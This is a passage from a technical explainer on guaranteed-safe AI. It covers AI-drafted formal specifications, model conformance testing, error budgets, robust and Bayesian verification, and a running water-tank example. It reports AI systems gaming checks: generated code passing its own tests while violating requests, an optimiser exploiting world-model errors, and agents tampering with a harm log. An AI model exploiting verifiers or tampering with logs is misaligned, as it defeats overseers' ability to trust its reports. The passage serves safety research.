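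Engineers could go further and learn the whole specification from people's choices, usually as a reward function. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even an unlimited amount of most kinds of data would fit several reward functions, and that people generally can't interpret a learned one.

### Specifications written by AI

Writing specifications takes expert time, but language models can draft them quickly. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the difference between what a user wants and what a program does the *intent gap*. It proposes turning the user's intent into statements that a machine can check, from a few tests to a full specification. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proof work, so a mistake in a drafted specification could undermine any safety guarantee that relies on it.

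A draft specification can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, identified this as a recurring problem. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The evidence is thin, and the review gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest certainty rating.

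*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models wrote specifications for 164 short programming problems. Each problem had about 756 correct examples on average and ten wrong ones. A specification passed if a language model could prove that it accepted every correct example and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote passing specifications for 28% of the problems, and the worst did so for 1.2%.

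These scores probably understate how many specifications were right. The same team also tested specifications written by human experts, and the best prover could confirm all the correct examples for only 30% of them. So a proof may fail because the prover is weak, not because the specification is wrong. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

Shashank tested more directly whether AI-written formalisations capture the intended meaning, using Claude 5.5 models on four hardware designs. All 98 formalisations were well formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning. When designs were checked against the models' own formal statements, 56 of 244 violated requirements passed.

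The protocol instead has two models formalise each requirement without seeing the design or each other's work. If their versions differ, a program finds a case on which they disagree, and a person decides which version is right. The protocol approved none of the 244 violations, but it automatically accepted only 31 of 104 formalisations on the reference designs, so people had to review the rest.

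Agreement between models was less reliable than disagreement. In ten programming tasks, three models wrote code that passed their own tests but violated the request 33 times. The protocol caught 30 of these violations. It missed the other three, all in one task, because both formalisers and all three programmers misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way. Shashank planted contradictions and ambiguities in the requests, so these figures don't show how often ordinary requests go wrong.

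In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose a check that takes fewer resources. One model translates the formal specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the translation with that requirement. *claimcheck* tests this method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. About a third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so that a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits.

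The method scored 88% to 93%, depending on the language, where the score is the average of the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. A model that saw the requirement and the specification together in a single call scored 80% to 84%, or 83% to 89% when it was also given a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. When the translator could see the requirement, the share of faulty specifications the method rejected fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. With the strongest judge, though, a variant of the method did about as well as a single call with the list.

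All 182 faulty specifications in Dafny, one of the four languages, came with programs that passed formal verification, so the verifier would have caught none of them. The method caught 94.5% of them. That is a good rate for one short specification, but a long one can contain several errors. If four clauses are wrong and each has an independent 5.5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is about 20%. Amster and colleagues tested only single contracts and theorem statements, mostly with planted errors, and mistakes spread across a large world model could be harder to catch.

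For the tank, the method might translate a faulty draft as "the level is at most 120 cm at the end of the day". The council could compare that sentence with its own requirement without reading formal notation. Under Shashank's approach, the council would instead see a specific day on which the tank overflows at noon and drains by evening, and would have to decide whether that day is acceptable.

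## Testing the world model against reality

Policy A's certificate is a proof about the model, so it would stay valid even if the real tank went from normal to high in 10% of hours, rather than the 5% in the model, and broke its 2% limit. Only observations of the tank can show which figure is right.

Observations are better at refuting a model than at confirming it. If the model rules an event out, one clear sighting shows the model is wrong, but years without a sighting only put an upper limit on how often the event is likely to happen.

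### Choosing what to measure

Engineers test a world model in a loop. They derive a prediction from the model, choose a test in which an error would matter to the specification, and take measurements. If the measurements fall outside the prediction, the engineers widen the model until it covers the measurements, verify the policy again, and look for the next test.

Choosing the right test can save years of measurement. In the tank model, let a be the hourly chance of going from normal to high, h the chance of going from high to overflow, and s the chance of staying high. The certificate method then bounds the daily overflow probability at 24ah/(1 − s + a). Doubling each chance in turn shows which errors matter:

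| Chance per hour | In the model | If the real figure is | Daily overflow bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to high (a) | 5% | 10% | 2.4% |
| High to overflow (h) | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| High to high (s) | 9% | 18% | 1.4% |

Either of the first two errors would raise the bound above 2%, but the third would barely change it. The team should therefore focus on counting rises from normal and overflows from high.

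Widening the model makes it more likely to be true, but also makes it harder for a policy to pass. If the team replaces "5%" with "anything up to 10%", policy A no longer passes.

### Conformance testing

Engineers can test a nondeterministic model by recording real runs and checking that each lies within what the model allows. This is *conformance testing*.

For example, a model may say that the tank's level changes by at most 10 cm an hour. From 40 cm, it allows 30–50 cm after one hour and 20–60 cm after two. Suppose the recorded levels are 50 cm and then 25 cm. Both are within range, but the model doesn't allow a drop of 25 cm in an hour. Whether this run passes depends on which of three conformance relations the engineers use. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, define them and explain which properties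 each one carries over from the model to the real system:

- *Reachset conformance* requires each measurement to lie in the model's range for that moment. The run passes. This relation carries over claims such as "the level never exceeds 80 cm".
- *Trace conformance* requires the model to be able to produce the whole sequence of measurements. The run fails. This relation also carries over claims about sequences, such as "the level never drops by more than 10 cm in an hour".
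- *Simulation conformance* requires the model to reproduce the system's internal states as well, such as the wear on the pump. It carries over claims about those states, but engineers have to be able to measure them.

These claims carry over only if the relation holds for every possible run. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that engineers can check conformance only on the samples they have and can't prove it in general.

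They can, however, estimate how likely the next run is to conform. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) recorded eight braking tests on a car-brake test bench, at different temperatures and with dry, wet and corroded surfaces. They added uncertainty ranges to a simple brake model and made the ranges just wide enough for the model to enclose the measurements from six tests. The model also enclosed the measurements from the other two.

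If engineers fit p parameters to m tests, the expected chance that the model encloses a new test is at least 1 − p/(m + 1). This lower bound is 95% for five parameters and 99 tests, but only 14% for six parameters and six tests. Lützow and colleagues say that a useful guarantee for the brakes would need considerably more tests.

The formula also applies only if the new test is *exchangeable* with the old ones, as if someone had shuffled all the tests and picked the new one at random. All eight braking tests used the same pressure command, so the formula doesn't apply to braking with a different command.

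Random tests can easily miss a rare mismatch. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) instead treats testing as a search for starting conditions and inputs under which the model and the real system differ. A good search that finds no serious mismatch is stronger evidence for the model than the same number of random runs that find none. But the coverage formula doesn't apply to such a search, because the tests aren't a random sample.

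### Processor models and real chips

Proofs about software rely on a model of the processor, and one of CompCert's bugs was in its hardware model. Engineers test processor models with very short programs called *litmus tests*.

In one well-known litmus test, two processor cores share the variables x and y, which both start at 0. The first core sets x to 1 and then reads y, while the second sets y to 1 and then reads x. If the chip carried out the four steps one at a time, in program order on each core, at least one core would read 1. On many chips, including ordinary PC processors, both can read 0, because each core can do its read before the other core can see its write. Using a model that rules out this result, someone could validly prove that two programs never open the same valve at once, even though they sometimes would on the real chip.

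Testers run such programs millions of times with varied timing. If a result that the model forbids appears even once, either the model is wrong or the chip is faulty. If none appears, that supports the model only for those programs on that chip, since the next version of the chip may reorder more operations. A processor model should therefore allow every behavior the manufacturer permits, even if no current chip shows it.

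### Signal and WhatsApp

Models of software are convenient to test because engineers can log the software's steps in detail. In *From Specs to Apps* (September 2026), Said, Morio and colleagues compared real runs of Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web with formal models of the encryption protocol that both apps use. For each model, they proved that two users can authenticate each other and agree on a secret initial key, unless an attacker has already obtained certain other keys. A monitor called SpecMon then read a log of each app's network messages and cryptographic operations and rejected any event that the model didn't permit.

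An early version of the Signal model failed this test. It went straight from a fresh key to encrypting the first message, but the real app performs another key exchange first. The team added the missing step to the model. Before changing a model to allow something the app does, engineers have to check which of the two is wrong, or they may write a bug into the model as permitted behaviour.

The team then used a program to trigger random sequences of actions, including lost sessions and messages that arrived out of order. The monitor accepted all the resulting runs, which contained 995 recorded sends and receives for Signal and 917 for WhatsApp. It also accepted longer runs with 7,007 and 3,009 sends. This is good evidence for the WhatsApp model in particular, because the team had built that model from recorded runs and needed to test it on new ones.

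They also planted faults to test whether the monitor would detect them. It found a reused key in Signal, a missing key-generation step in the WhatsApp log, and a skipped signature check in both apps. It caught a leaked secret when the app sent it in an extra message or an extra field, but not when the app hid it in the text of an ordinary chat message, because the model doesn't restrict what users write.

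Acceptance shows that these runs followed the model, if the log was complete and correct. It doesn't cover side channels, how the apps store data, or code the tests never reached. The proofs also used a simplified version of the Signal model, so they depend on the argument that the simplification is sound.

### Intervals for the tank's probabilities

A run can't contradict a probabilistic rule such as "the level rises in 5% of hours", because any single hour is consistent with it, whether or not the level rises. Engineers have to test the rule by counting how often the level rises over many hours and comparing that share with 5%.

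The team records 1,000 hours that began with a normal level, and in 50 of them the level rose to high. The observed rate is 5%, and an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. If the true rate were 3.7%, the chance of seeing 50 or more rises would be about 2.5%, and if it were 6.5%, the chance of seeing 50 or fewer would also be about 2.5%.

In 1,000 hours that began with a high level, the team counts 10 overflows, which gives an interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Each interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so the team can be at least 90% confident that both intervals are right, even if their errors are related. The proof then has to cover every pair of rates, one from each interval.

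The level is high in only about 5% of hours, so collecting 1,000 high hours takes more than two years. The team could instead fill the tank on purpose and finish in six weeks. But the level usually gets high during storms, when more water is still flowing in, so a test in dry weather could make overflows seem rarer than they are.

The intervals also assume the hours are independent. If the 50 rises came from ten storms with five rises each, the data are closer to ten observations than fifty, and the first interval widens to roughly 2.4% to 9.2%.

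Testing predictions about very rare events takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in a million hours, the team needs to observe about 3 million hours, or some 340 years, in which it never happens. A thousand identical tanks could supply those hours in about four months, but only if they are alike and a single event, such as a storm, can't make many of them fail together.

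Dalrymple and colleagues mention a shortcut from safety engineering. If each of two backup components fails in at most one hour in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together in at most one hour in a million. Supporting the rate for one component takes only about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure. But engineers must then justify the independence assumption, because one lightning strike could disable both components. Checking the joint failure rate directly would still take 340 years.

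### The error budget

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the risk that remains when a model may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the tank model fails with probability at most 0.1% an hour, the guarantee for 24 hours is 0.999²⁴, or about 97.6%. Even a perfect proof leaves a risk of up to 2.4%, which is more than the tank's limit.

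Policy A's certificate already allows a 1.25% risk of overflow, which brings the total to about 3.6%. To keep the total within 2%, the team can allow only 0.75% a day for model failures, or about one failure in 3,200 hours. Supporting that rate would take about 13 months without a failure. If the council still wants its road requirement met, the same 0.75% must also cover burst pipes and sensor errors.

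Model failures can be hard to count. If the model predicts that the level will rise by at most 10 cm an hour, a rise of 15 cm in an hour is an obvious failure. But if the chance of a rise goes from 5% to 10% for one hour, nobody can tell from that hour alone.

The formula is conservative because it counts every model failure as an overflow, although many would be harmless. But it assumes that the limit on ε holds whatever the policy does, and a policy that an AI has optimised against the model can make this assumption false.

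### Why optimisation finds the model's errors

The three-state model treats all normal levels alike. Suppose the level is just below the high threshold in 8% of normal hours, and 40% of those hours end with a high level, compared with only 2% of the other normal hours. Overall, about 5% of normal hours then end with a high level, which matches the 50 rises in 1,000 hours.

An AI then looks for the policy that uses the least electricity among those the verifier accepts. It finds policy B, which saves power by pumping less and keeps the level just below the threshold. According to the model, this adds no risk because the level is still normal. In reality, the chance of a rise is now 40% in almost every normal hour, and the tank overflows on about 7% of days, although the verifier's bound is still 1.25%.

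The original data were correct, but only about 80 of the 1,000 hours were near the threshold, so the danger didn't show up in the average. Precautions use electricity, and the model shows no benefit from a precaution against a danger it leaves out. A search for the policy that uses the least electricity will therefore tend to drop that precaution, even if the AI doesn't know about the error or intend any harm.

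Random errors in the data have a similar effect. Suppose an AI compares 100 pump settings, each of which causes an overflow in 1% of high hours. If the team tests each setting for 1,000 high hours, most will show around 10 overflows, but the luckiest will typically show about 3, and the AI will pick it. The 95% interval for that setting ends just below 0.9%, which excludes the true rate of 1%. The 95% confidence applies to a setting chosen before anyone looks at the results, not to the best of 100.

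The team can correct for this by widening the 100 intervals so that they all hold at once, which raises the upper end for the chosen setting to about 1.5%. It can also retest the chosen setting and use only the new data.

To fix the problem with policy B, the team has to test the tank near the threshold, split the normal state in two and verify again. More data from ordinary operation wouldn't help, because hours under policy B are not exchangeable with earlier ones. The AI may then find another weakness in the revised model, so the team should repeat the process with each new policy. The team could also restrict the AI to conditions that the data cover well, though this would sacrifice some electricity.

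A learned world model can still have this problem even when it is highly accurate on past data. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) distinguishes predicting what is likely from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions, as a new policy does. Zou adds that learned world models often leave their assumptions and limits unstated. Engineers may therefore fail to notice when a policy goes outside them.

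### Is the world too complex to model?

Some critics doubt that anyone could build a good enough model of the systems that matter most. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one approach among several but says that many papers substantially overclaim. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a molecular simulation of an entire human body, and that even with such a simulation, nobody could measure the body's starting state in enough detail.

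*In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replies to both critics that a model can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Similarly, engineers don't need a weather forecast to know the most water the tank's inlet pipe can deliver in an hour.

For viruses, Ammann proposes checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would cover only infection, so toxins would need a separate check. Ammann accepts that the full plan was too hard for the technology of the time.

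This reply refutes the claim that a model must reproduce everything. But if a model allows too much, it may be impossible to prove anything useful with it. The ACAS X team built a useful model of aircraft under stated assumptions, so a commenter on Ammann's post goes too far in calling it "risible" to claim that sound models which still support useful proofs are feasible. The worry is justified for models of people, though. Placing no limits on what the tank's operator might do raised the overflow bound to 26.7%, and an AI that talks to the public can affect far more than one pump.

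Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety method rests on assumptions, and they make two further replies. One is that the world model can include an estimate of its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. This is right, and it prevents false confidence if the estimate is accurate. But the remaining guarantee may still be too weak to use. An error rate of 0.1% an hour is already too high for the tank, and there may be no good way to estimate the rate for an economy.

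The other reply is that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI reliably carrying out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for those plans to work, it should also be predictable enough for people to build an accurate model of it and use that model to verify the AI.

This argument is weaker than it seems. An attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover every plan the AI might try. An attacker can also watch the results and adjust, so it doesn't have to predict everything in advance. And an AI can cause serious harm by accident, without any plan. The argument does show that a long plan with no chance to adjust depends on regularities that a model could capture in principle, but not that people could write such a model in a form they can audit.

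The objection therefore fails for systems with known physical limits or few channels, but still holds for open-ended influence on people and societies. Ammann largely accepts this division. He describes guaranteed-safe AI as best suited to well-understood systems without chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

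Ammann expects AI to extend this range by helping people build models faster. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing a learned collection of models by checking that it gives enough weight to models scientists have already proposed. Passing would show that the AI hadn't discarded those models, but not that any of them was right. AI can also design better experiments and run more of them at once, but it can't make storms come more often, so a team with one tank would still need about two years to observe 1,000 naturally high hours.

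## Verifying against many plausible models

From a thousand hours of measurements, the tank's engineers can estimate ranges but not exact figures. Their best estimate is that the level goes from normal to high (N to H) in 5% of hours, but the counts also fit 4% or 6%. They widen the ranges to allow for slow changes, using 3% to 8% for this chance and 0.4% to 2% for the chance of going from high to overflow (H to O). The chance of staying high is still 9%, and this example leaves out the operator.

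Policy A passes under the best estimates, with a bound of 1.25% a day. If the real chances are 8% and 2%, the bound is 3.9%, almost twice the limit. A proof based only on the best estimates does not cover that case, which is why the definition of guaranteed-safe AI also allows a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them.

### Known and unknown odds

Engineers who have installed hundreds of similar tanks may know how common each rate of rise is. They can then give every candidate model a probability and update it as data come in. Uncertainty that can be handled this way is called *Bayesian*. But nobody has trustworthy odds on whether a developer will pave the field uphill next year and send more rain into the tank. Uncertainty without such odds is called *Knightian*, after the economist Frank Knight.

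A verifier that has no probabilities for its models has to check all of them, just as it has to check every nondeterministic possibility within a single model. Most real systems involve both kinds of uncertainty, and Ammann wants ARIA's modelling language to handle them in one framework.

### The worst case over a model set

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model with states, actions and a fixed probability for each possible next state. A *robust MDP* replaces the fixed probabilities with a set of allowed ones. If the set gives a range for each probability, as it does for the tank, the model is an *interval MDP*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust MDP as a game in which the controller chooses an action, and then an imaginary opponent called "nature" chooses the most harmful probabilities in the set.

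A program can solve this game by working backwards from the end of the day. Let W_k(s) be the greatest possible probability of an overflow within k hours, starting from state s. When no time is left, W₀ is 1 in state O and 0 in N and H. Each further hour adds one step:

W_{k+1}(s) = max over p in P(s) of Σ p(s′) W_k(s′)

This is the robust backward recursion for a fixed policy, where P(s) is the set of allowed distributions over the next state s′. To find the best policy, the program computes the maximum for each action and picks the action with the smallest maximum.

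With intervals, the maximum takes only a few additions. The program gives each next state its minimum probability, then hands out what is left, starting with the most dangerous state. From H, the minimums are 0.4% for O, 9% for H and 89% for N, which add up to 98.4%. The remaining 1.6% all goes to O and raises its probability to 2%. For policy A, the recursion gives:

| Hours left | Worst case from N | Worst case from H |
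|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 2.18% |
| 3 | 0.32% | 2.34% |
| 24 | 3.7% | 5.6% |

Nature picks 8% and 2% every time, the top of both ranges, because H is always more dangerous than N. From H the tank can overflow within the hour, and it is also more likely to be high an hour later (9%, against at most 8% from N). So moving probability from N to H, or from N to O, always increases the risk. In a larger model the worst choice can change with the time left, so the program has to recompute it at each step.

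The exact worst case for policy A is about 3.7%, so no proof could show that it is under 2%, and the AI has to propose a different policy. The team has already dropped the power-saving policy from the previous section, and from here on "policy B" means a new policy that starts draining the tank earlier. It uses more electricity, but the level goes from normal to high in only 1% to 3% of hours. The other ranges stay the same.

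The certificate for policy B has B(N) = 0, B(H) = 1/47, B(O) = 1 and an hourly allowance of c = 0.03/47. The checker tests it at the upper ends of the ranges:

- From N, the expected next score is at most 0.03 × 1/47, so the rise is at most 0.03/47.
- From H, the expected next score is at most 0.02 + 0.09 × 1/47 = 1.03/47. The present score is 1/47, so the rise is again at most 0.03/47.

After 24 hours the bound is 24 × 0.03/47, or 1.53%, so policy B passes. These two checks cover every model in the set, because the expected score is greatest at the upper ends. But policy B leaves only 0.47% a day for burst pipes, sensor errors and other causes outside the model, compared with the 0.75% that policy A left under the best estimates.

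### The price of letting nature choose afresh

The formal definition lets a world model return a set of distributions, called a *credal set*, for each step. From H, the tank's credal set contains every distribution that gives O between 0.4% and 2%, H exactly 9% and N the rest. A credal set with one member is an ordinary probability distribution, while one with every possible distribution expresses complete ignorance of what comes next.

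The recursion treats the credal sets as independent, so any distribution allowed in N can be combined with any allowed in H, and the distributions can change every hour. A model set with this independence across states and actions is called *rectangular*. The proof therefore still holds if the rates drift slowly or depend on the weather, as long as they stay in range. A rectangular set can also include combinations that could never occur.

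Suppose the team is unsure where the tank's "high" mark is. If the mark is low, the level reaches it in 8% of hours but then overflows in only 0.4%. If the mark is high, the figures are 3% and 2%. Policy A's bound is 0.78% in the first case and 1.53% in the second, so it would pass in both. For models on the straight line between these two, the bound never exceeds about 1.72%. But a rectangular set, which lets the two figures vary independently, also includes 8% together with 2%, and policy A fails under that pair.

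The team could drop rectangularity and check policy A separately under each position of the mark. This is easy for a short list of models and one fixed policy, but much harder in general. Suilen and colleagues report that a program can evaluate a policy in polynomial time for convex rectangular sets when later rewards count for less, but that the problem is NP-hard for sets that link different states. The best policy may also need memory and random choices, since past observations can help reveal which model is true.

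An auditor should also ask exactly what nature may do, because papers often leave this unstated. In one of Suilen and colleagues' examples, the controller can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if nature must choose without seeing the controller's latest action, but only 55 if nature sees that action first.

### How large the models can be

The recursion itself runs fast. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) runs it on graphics processors and substantially outperformed existing tools in time and memory. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and Chatterjee, 2026) proves favourable running-time bounds for two common kinds of set, one limiting the error in each probability and the other the total error in each distribution. It also proves hardness results for sets that measure error in other ways. The remaining problem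 is that the number of states grows rapidly as components are added, as with the ten tanks earlier.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, reduce this problem by using the fact that components often behave independently. Multiplying the components' probability ranges together is simple, but it allows combinations that cannot occur. Suppose one component works with a probability of 20% to 60% and another with a probability of 10% to 30%. The probability that both work can be 18% only if the true figures are 60% and 30%, in which case the probability that only the first works must be 42%. Multiplying the ranges would also allow 14%. The researchers add linear constraints that remove most of these impossible combinations.

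The largest test was a drone model with 262,144 states and 21.7 million transitions. Checking every extreme combination took 2,126 seconds, while the new method took 191 seconds and gave the same guaranteed value, 0.69. Simple multiplication took 90 seconds but guaranteed only 0.63. Across seven models, simple multiplication made the guarantee 8% to 36% worse.

Independence also reduces the data needed. A team that wants 99.99% confidence in a whole model has to divide the permitted error among all its unknown probabilities, so each needs a very reliable range. With fewer separate unknowns, each observation narrows the ranges more. In an aircraft model, Schnitzer and colleagues used 60,000 recorded runs to match a guarantee that took a million runs without this method.

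These models are large for the field, but a model of how an AI affects an economy would need far more structure of this kind, and nobody knows whether economies have it.

### Averaging over a posterior

If the team has odds for its models, it can use Bayes' rule. Each model starts with a *prior* probability. The team multiplies this by the probability that the model gave to the observed data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These *posterior* probabilities serve as weights for the average risk:

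P(overflow | data) = Σ P(model | data) × P(overflow | model)

An average over the models uses everything the team knows and gives implausible models little influence. It is often the sensible figure when the harm can be repaired, but it can look acceptable even when one of the models predicts a disaster.

Suppose the posterior gives 95% probability to a model in which the tank overflows on 0.5% of days, and 5% to a model in which a partly blocked drain makes it overflow on 25% of days. The average is 0.475% + 1.25%, or about 1.7%, so the policy passes. Yet there is a 5% chance that the road floods about one day in four. The problem is worse for 1,000 tanks that share a design. The average is about 17 overflows a day, but the real number will be about 5 or about 250.

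The team can find such a minority by listing each model's weight beside the risk under that model. It can also learn from experience, because 30 days without an overflow would cut the blocked-drain model's weight from 5% to about 0.001%. For a harm that can happen only once, experience would come too late to prevent it.

### A guarantee for most models

Sometimes nobody can write down the distribution over models, but engineers can draw samples from it. Every day's wind, for example, gives a drone a slightly different environment. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, turn such samples into a guarantee as follows:

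1. Train a policy on one group of sampled environments and set another group aside for verification.
2. In each environment in the second group, record many runs and use them to put a range on every probability.
3. Compute the policy's worst-case performance within those ranges, and take the lowest result as the guaranteed level.
4. Calculate the greatest plausible chance that a new environment from the same source would fall below that level.

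If the engineers knew each environment exactly, the last step would be simple. If more than a fraction ε of all environments were worse than the guaranteed level, the chance that 300 random samples included none of them would be less than (1 − ε)³⁰⁰, which is 1% when ε is about 1.5%. The engineers could then say with 99% confidence that at most about 1.5% of environments are worse than the guaranteed level.

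The real environments are known only from recorded runs, so a few of the 300 results may be wrong. Allowing for this raises the bound to 2.7%. In the drone test, the policy's true worst performance in the verification group was 0.7110, and the guaranteed level was 0.7100. About 0.3% of new environments fell below the guaranteed level, so the 2.7% bound held but was loose. Engineers can discard the five worst samples, which may give a better guaranteed level but raises the bound to 5.2%.

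Such a statement contains two probabilities. The 99% is the confidence that the sample was not misleading, and the 2.7% is the share of environments that the guarantee may not cover. Suppose a manufacturer shows that a policy keeps the daily chance of overflow within 2% at all but 2.7% of sites. The tank might overflow every day at the uncovered sites, so the daily risk at a random site could be as high as 4.6%. To lower this to 2%, the manufacturer could require a bound of 1.25% at each sampled site and let at most 0.75% of sites break it. That would take 612 exactly known sites, all of which would have to pass.

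As with the brake tests, the guarantee stops applying if new environments come from a different source.

### Bounding harm under the true theory

Averaging over models can hide one that predicts danger, but requiring safety under every conceivable model would rule out almost every action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a bound between the two. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the committee votes, the others could outvote that member. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate is always safe, but some members' theories are much less plausible than others.

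In the simpler of the two results, the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. A program scores each theory by multiplying its posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then picks the theory with the highest score. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's posterior is then no higher than the true theory's, but its score is at least as high, so the probability of harm it predicts must be an upper limit on the true probability. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

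The second result covers data that are not independent, as happens when an AI's actions change what it observes next. If the data come from the true theory, then 1 divided by that theory's posterior is a supermartingale, the kind of quantity used in the certificates with no time limit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

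The program can therefore keep a shortlist of plausible theories. It ranks theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the true probability of harm from any action at any time is at most the highest probability predicted by any theory on the list.

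Suppose the true theory's prior is 10% and δ is 5%. Then α has to be below 0.5%. The blocked-drain model has a posterior of 5%, so it easily qualifies for the shortlist. It predicts an overflow on 25% of days, so the verifier rejects the policy that passed when the models' predictions were averaged.

The result requires the exactly correct theory to have a positive prior, and someone has to choose α without knowing that prior. If there are billions of theories and the true one has a prior of one in a billion, α has to be below one in 20 billion. With α that low, the shortlist may contain a theory that predicts harm from almost any action.

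A small experiment showed this trade-off. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an "explosion" that ended the game. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. The agent often exploded when α was near 1, because the guardrail rejected few options. Intermediate values of α did about as well as the plain posterior average. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per choice, because 25 choices at that risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

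Bengio and colleagues also consider the case where someone tampers with the log of harm. One theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the log shows harm. The two make identical predictions until the tampering occurs, so earlier data can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, both stay on the shortlist. An AI that counts tampering as harm can then avoid the first instance of it, before there is any evidence of what tampering would do.

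Turning these bounds into a working guardrail would require efficient ways to estimate posteriors over very large theories and to search for cautious theories. A neural network that estimates the posteriors will make errors, which an AI may learn to exploit. The 2024 paper leaves these problems open. It also leaves open the problem of too much caution, but suggests letting the AI learn from a mentor.

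*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops that suggestion. The paper's agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty about the world makes optimising risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero, and that the agent's own optimising policy will not cause any given event with a short enough description until a mentor has caused it. The agent reasons over a universal class of theories, so no computer could run it exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work. In their 2026 work on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the posterior rather than the unknown truth, so their guarantee does not cover hazards that the posterior misses.

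### Infra-Bayesianism

Ordinary Bayesian theory works best when one of the candidate theories is exactly right, but an AI can't have an exact theory of the whole world, because the world is more complicated than the AI. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, replaces exact theories with partial ones. A hypothesis might be "the inlet never delivers more than 200 litres an hour", with no claim about when it rains. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the set. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy's work as one way to build nondeterminism into mathematical models.

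The theory's main technical contribution is a rule for learning. If an agent only updates every distribution in a set on each new observation, it may abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt earlier. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, the agent also records how much probability each distribution gave to what happened, and how well the plan would have done if something else had happened. With that record, the plan that looked best at the start still looks best after new observations.

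Partial hypotheses appeal to guaranteed-safe AI because they can be true even when every detailed model is false. Their drawback is the caution that usually comes with worst-case analysis. The work so far is mostly theoretical, and someone who wants to verify a controller today would use interval MDPs.

### Choosing how wide to make the set

If the set is too narrow, the true model may lie outside it. Suppose the set allows at most a 3% chance that the level goes from normal to high in an hour under policy B, but the true chance is 5%, and 2% of high hours end in an overflow. The bound for the real tank is then 2.5%, which is over the limit. Counting the rises would reveal the error. A 5% chance gives about 50 rises in 1,000 normal hours, and if the chance never exceeded 3%, the probability of seeing 50 or more would be below 0.1%.

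A Bayesian analysis can fail less visibly, because if the true theory has a prior probability of zero, the posterior usually settles on the theories closest to it and can become almost certain of a wrong one. The team should therefore test whether the favoured theory predicts new data well, and not only whether it outperforms its rivals.

If the set of models is too wide, every policy fails verification, including the simple backup. The team can then look at the worst-case model. If that model is physically impossible, perhaps because it combines two rates that never occur together, the team can exclude it and record why. If it is possible, the rejection is correct and the team needs better data or a safer policy.

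To decide between these, the team can work out what policy A would need to pass. With rises in 8% of hours, it would pass only if overflows followed at most 1.03% of high hours. The team has observed a rate of 1%, so it would need data from roughly 400,000 high hours to lower the top of its range to 1.03%, and changing the policy is much quicker than collecting that much data.

The same calculation shows that policy B would still pass if the level rose in up to 3.9% of hours instead of 3%, or if up to 2.6% of high hours ended in an overflow instead of 2%. Reporting these margins is more informative than reporting only "pass", because a reviewer who thinks the ranges are slightly too narrow can see whether wider ones would change the result.

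The team should set the width of its ranges before it sees the verifier's result. It can start from ranges with a stated confidence and widen them for conditions the data don't cover, such as a wetter season or a worn pump. If it instead narrows the ranges until its preferred policy passes, the stated confidence is no longer valid.

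## Checking that a proof is not empty

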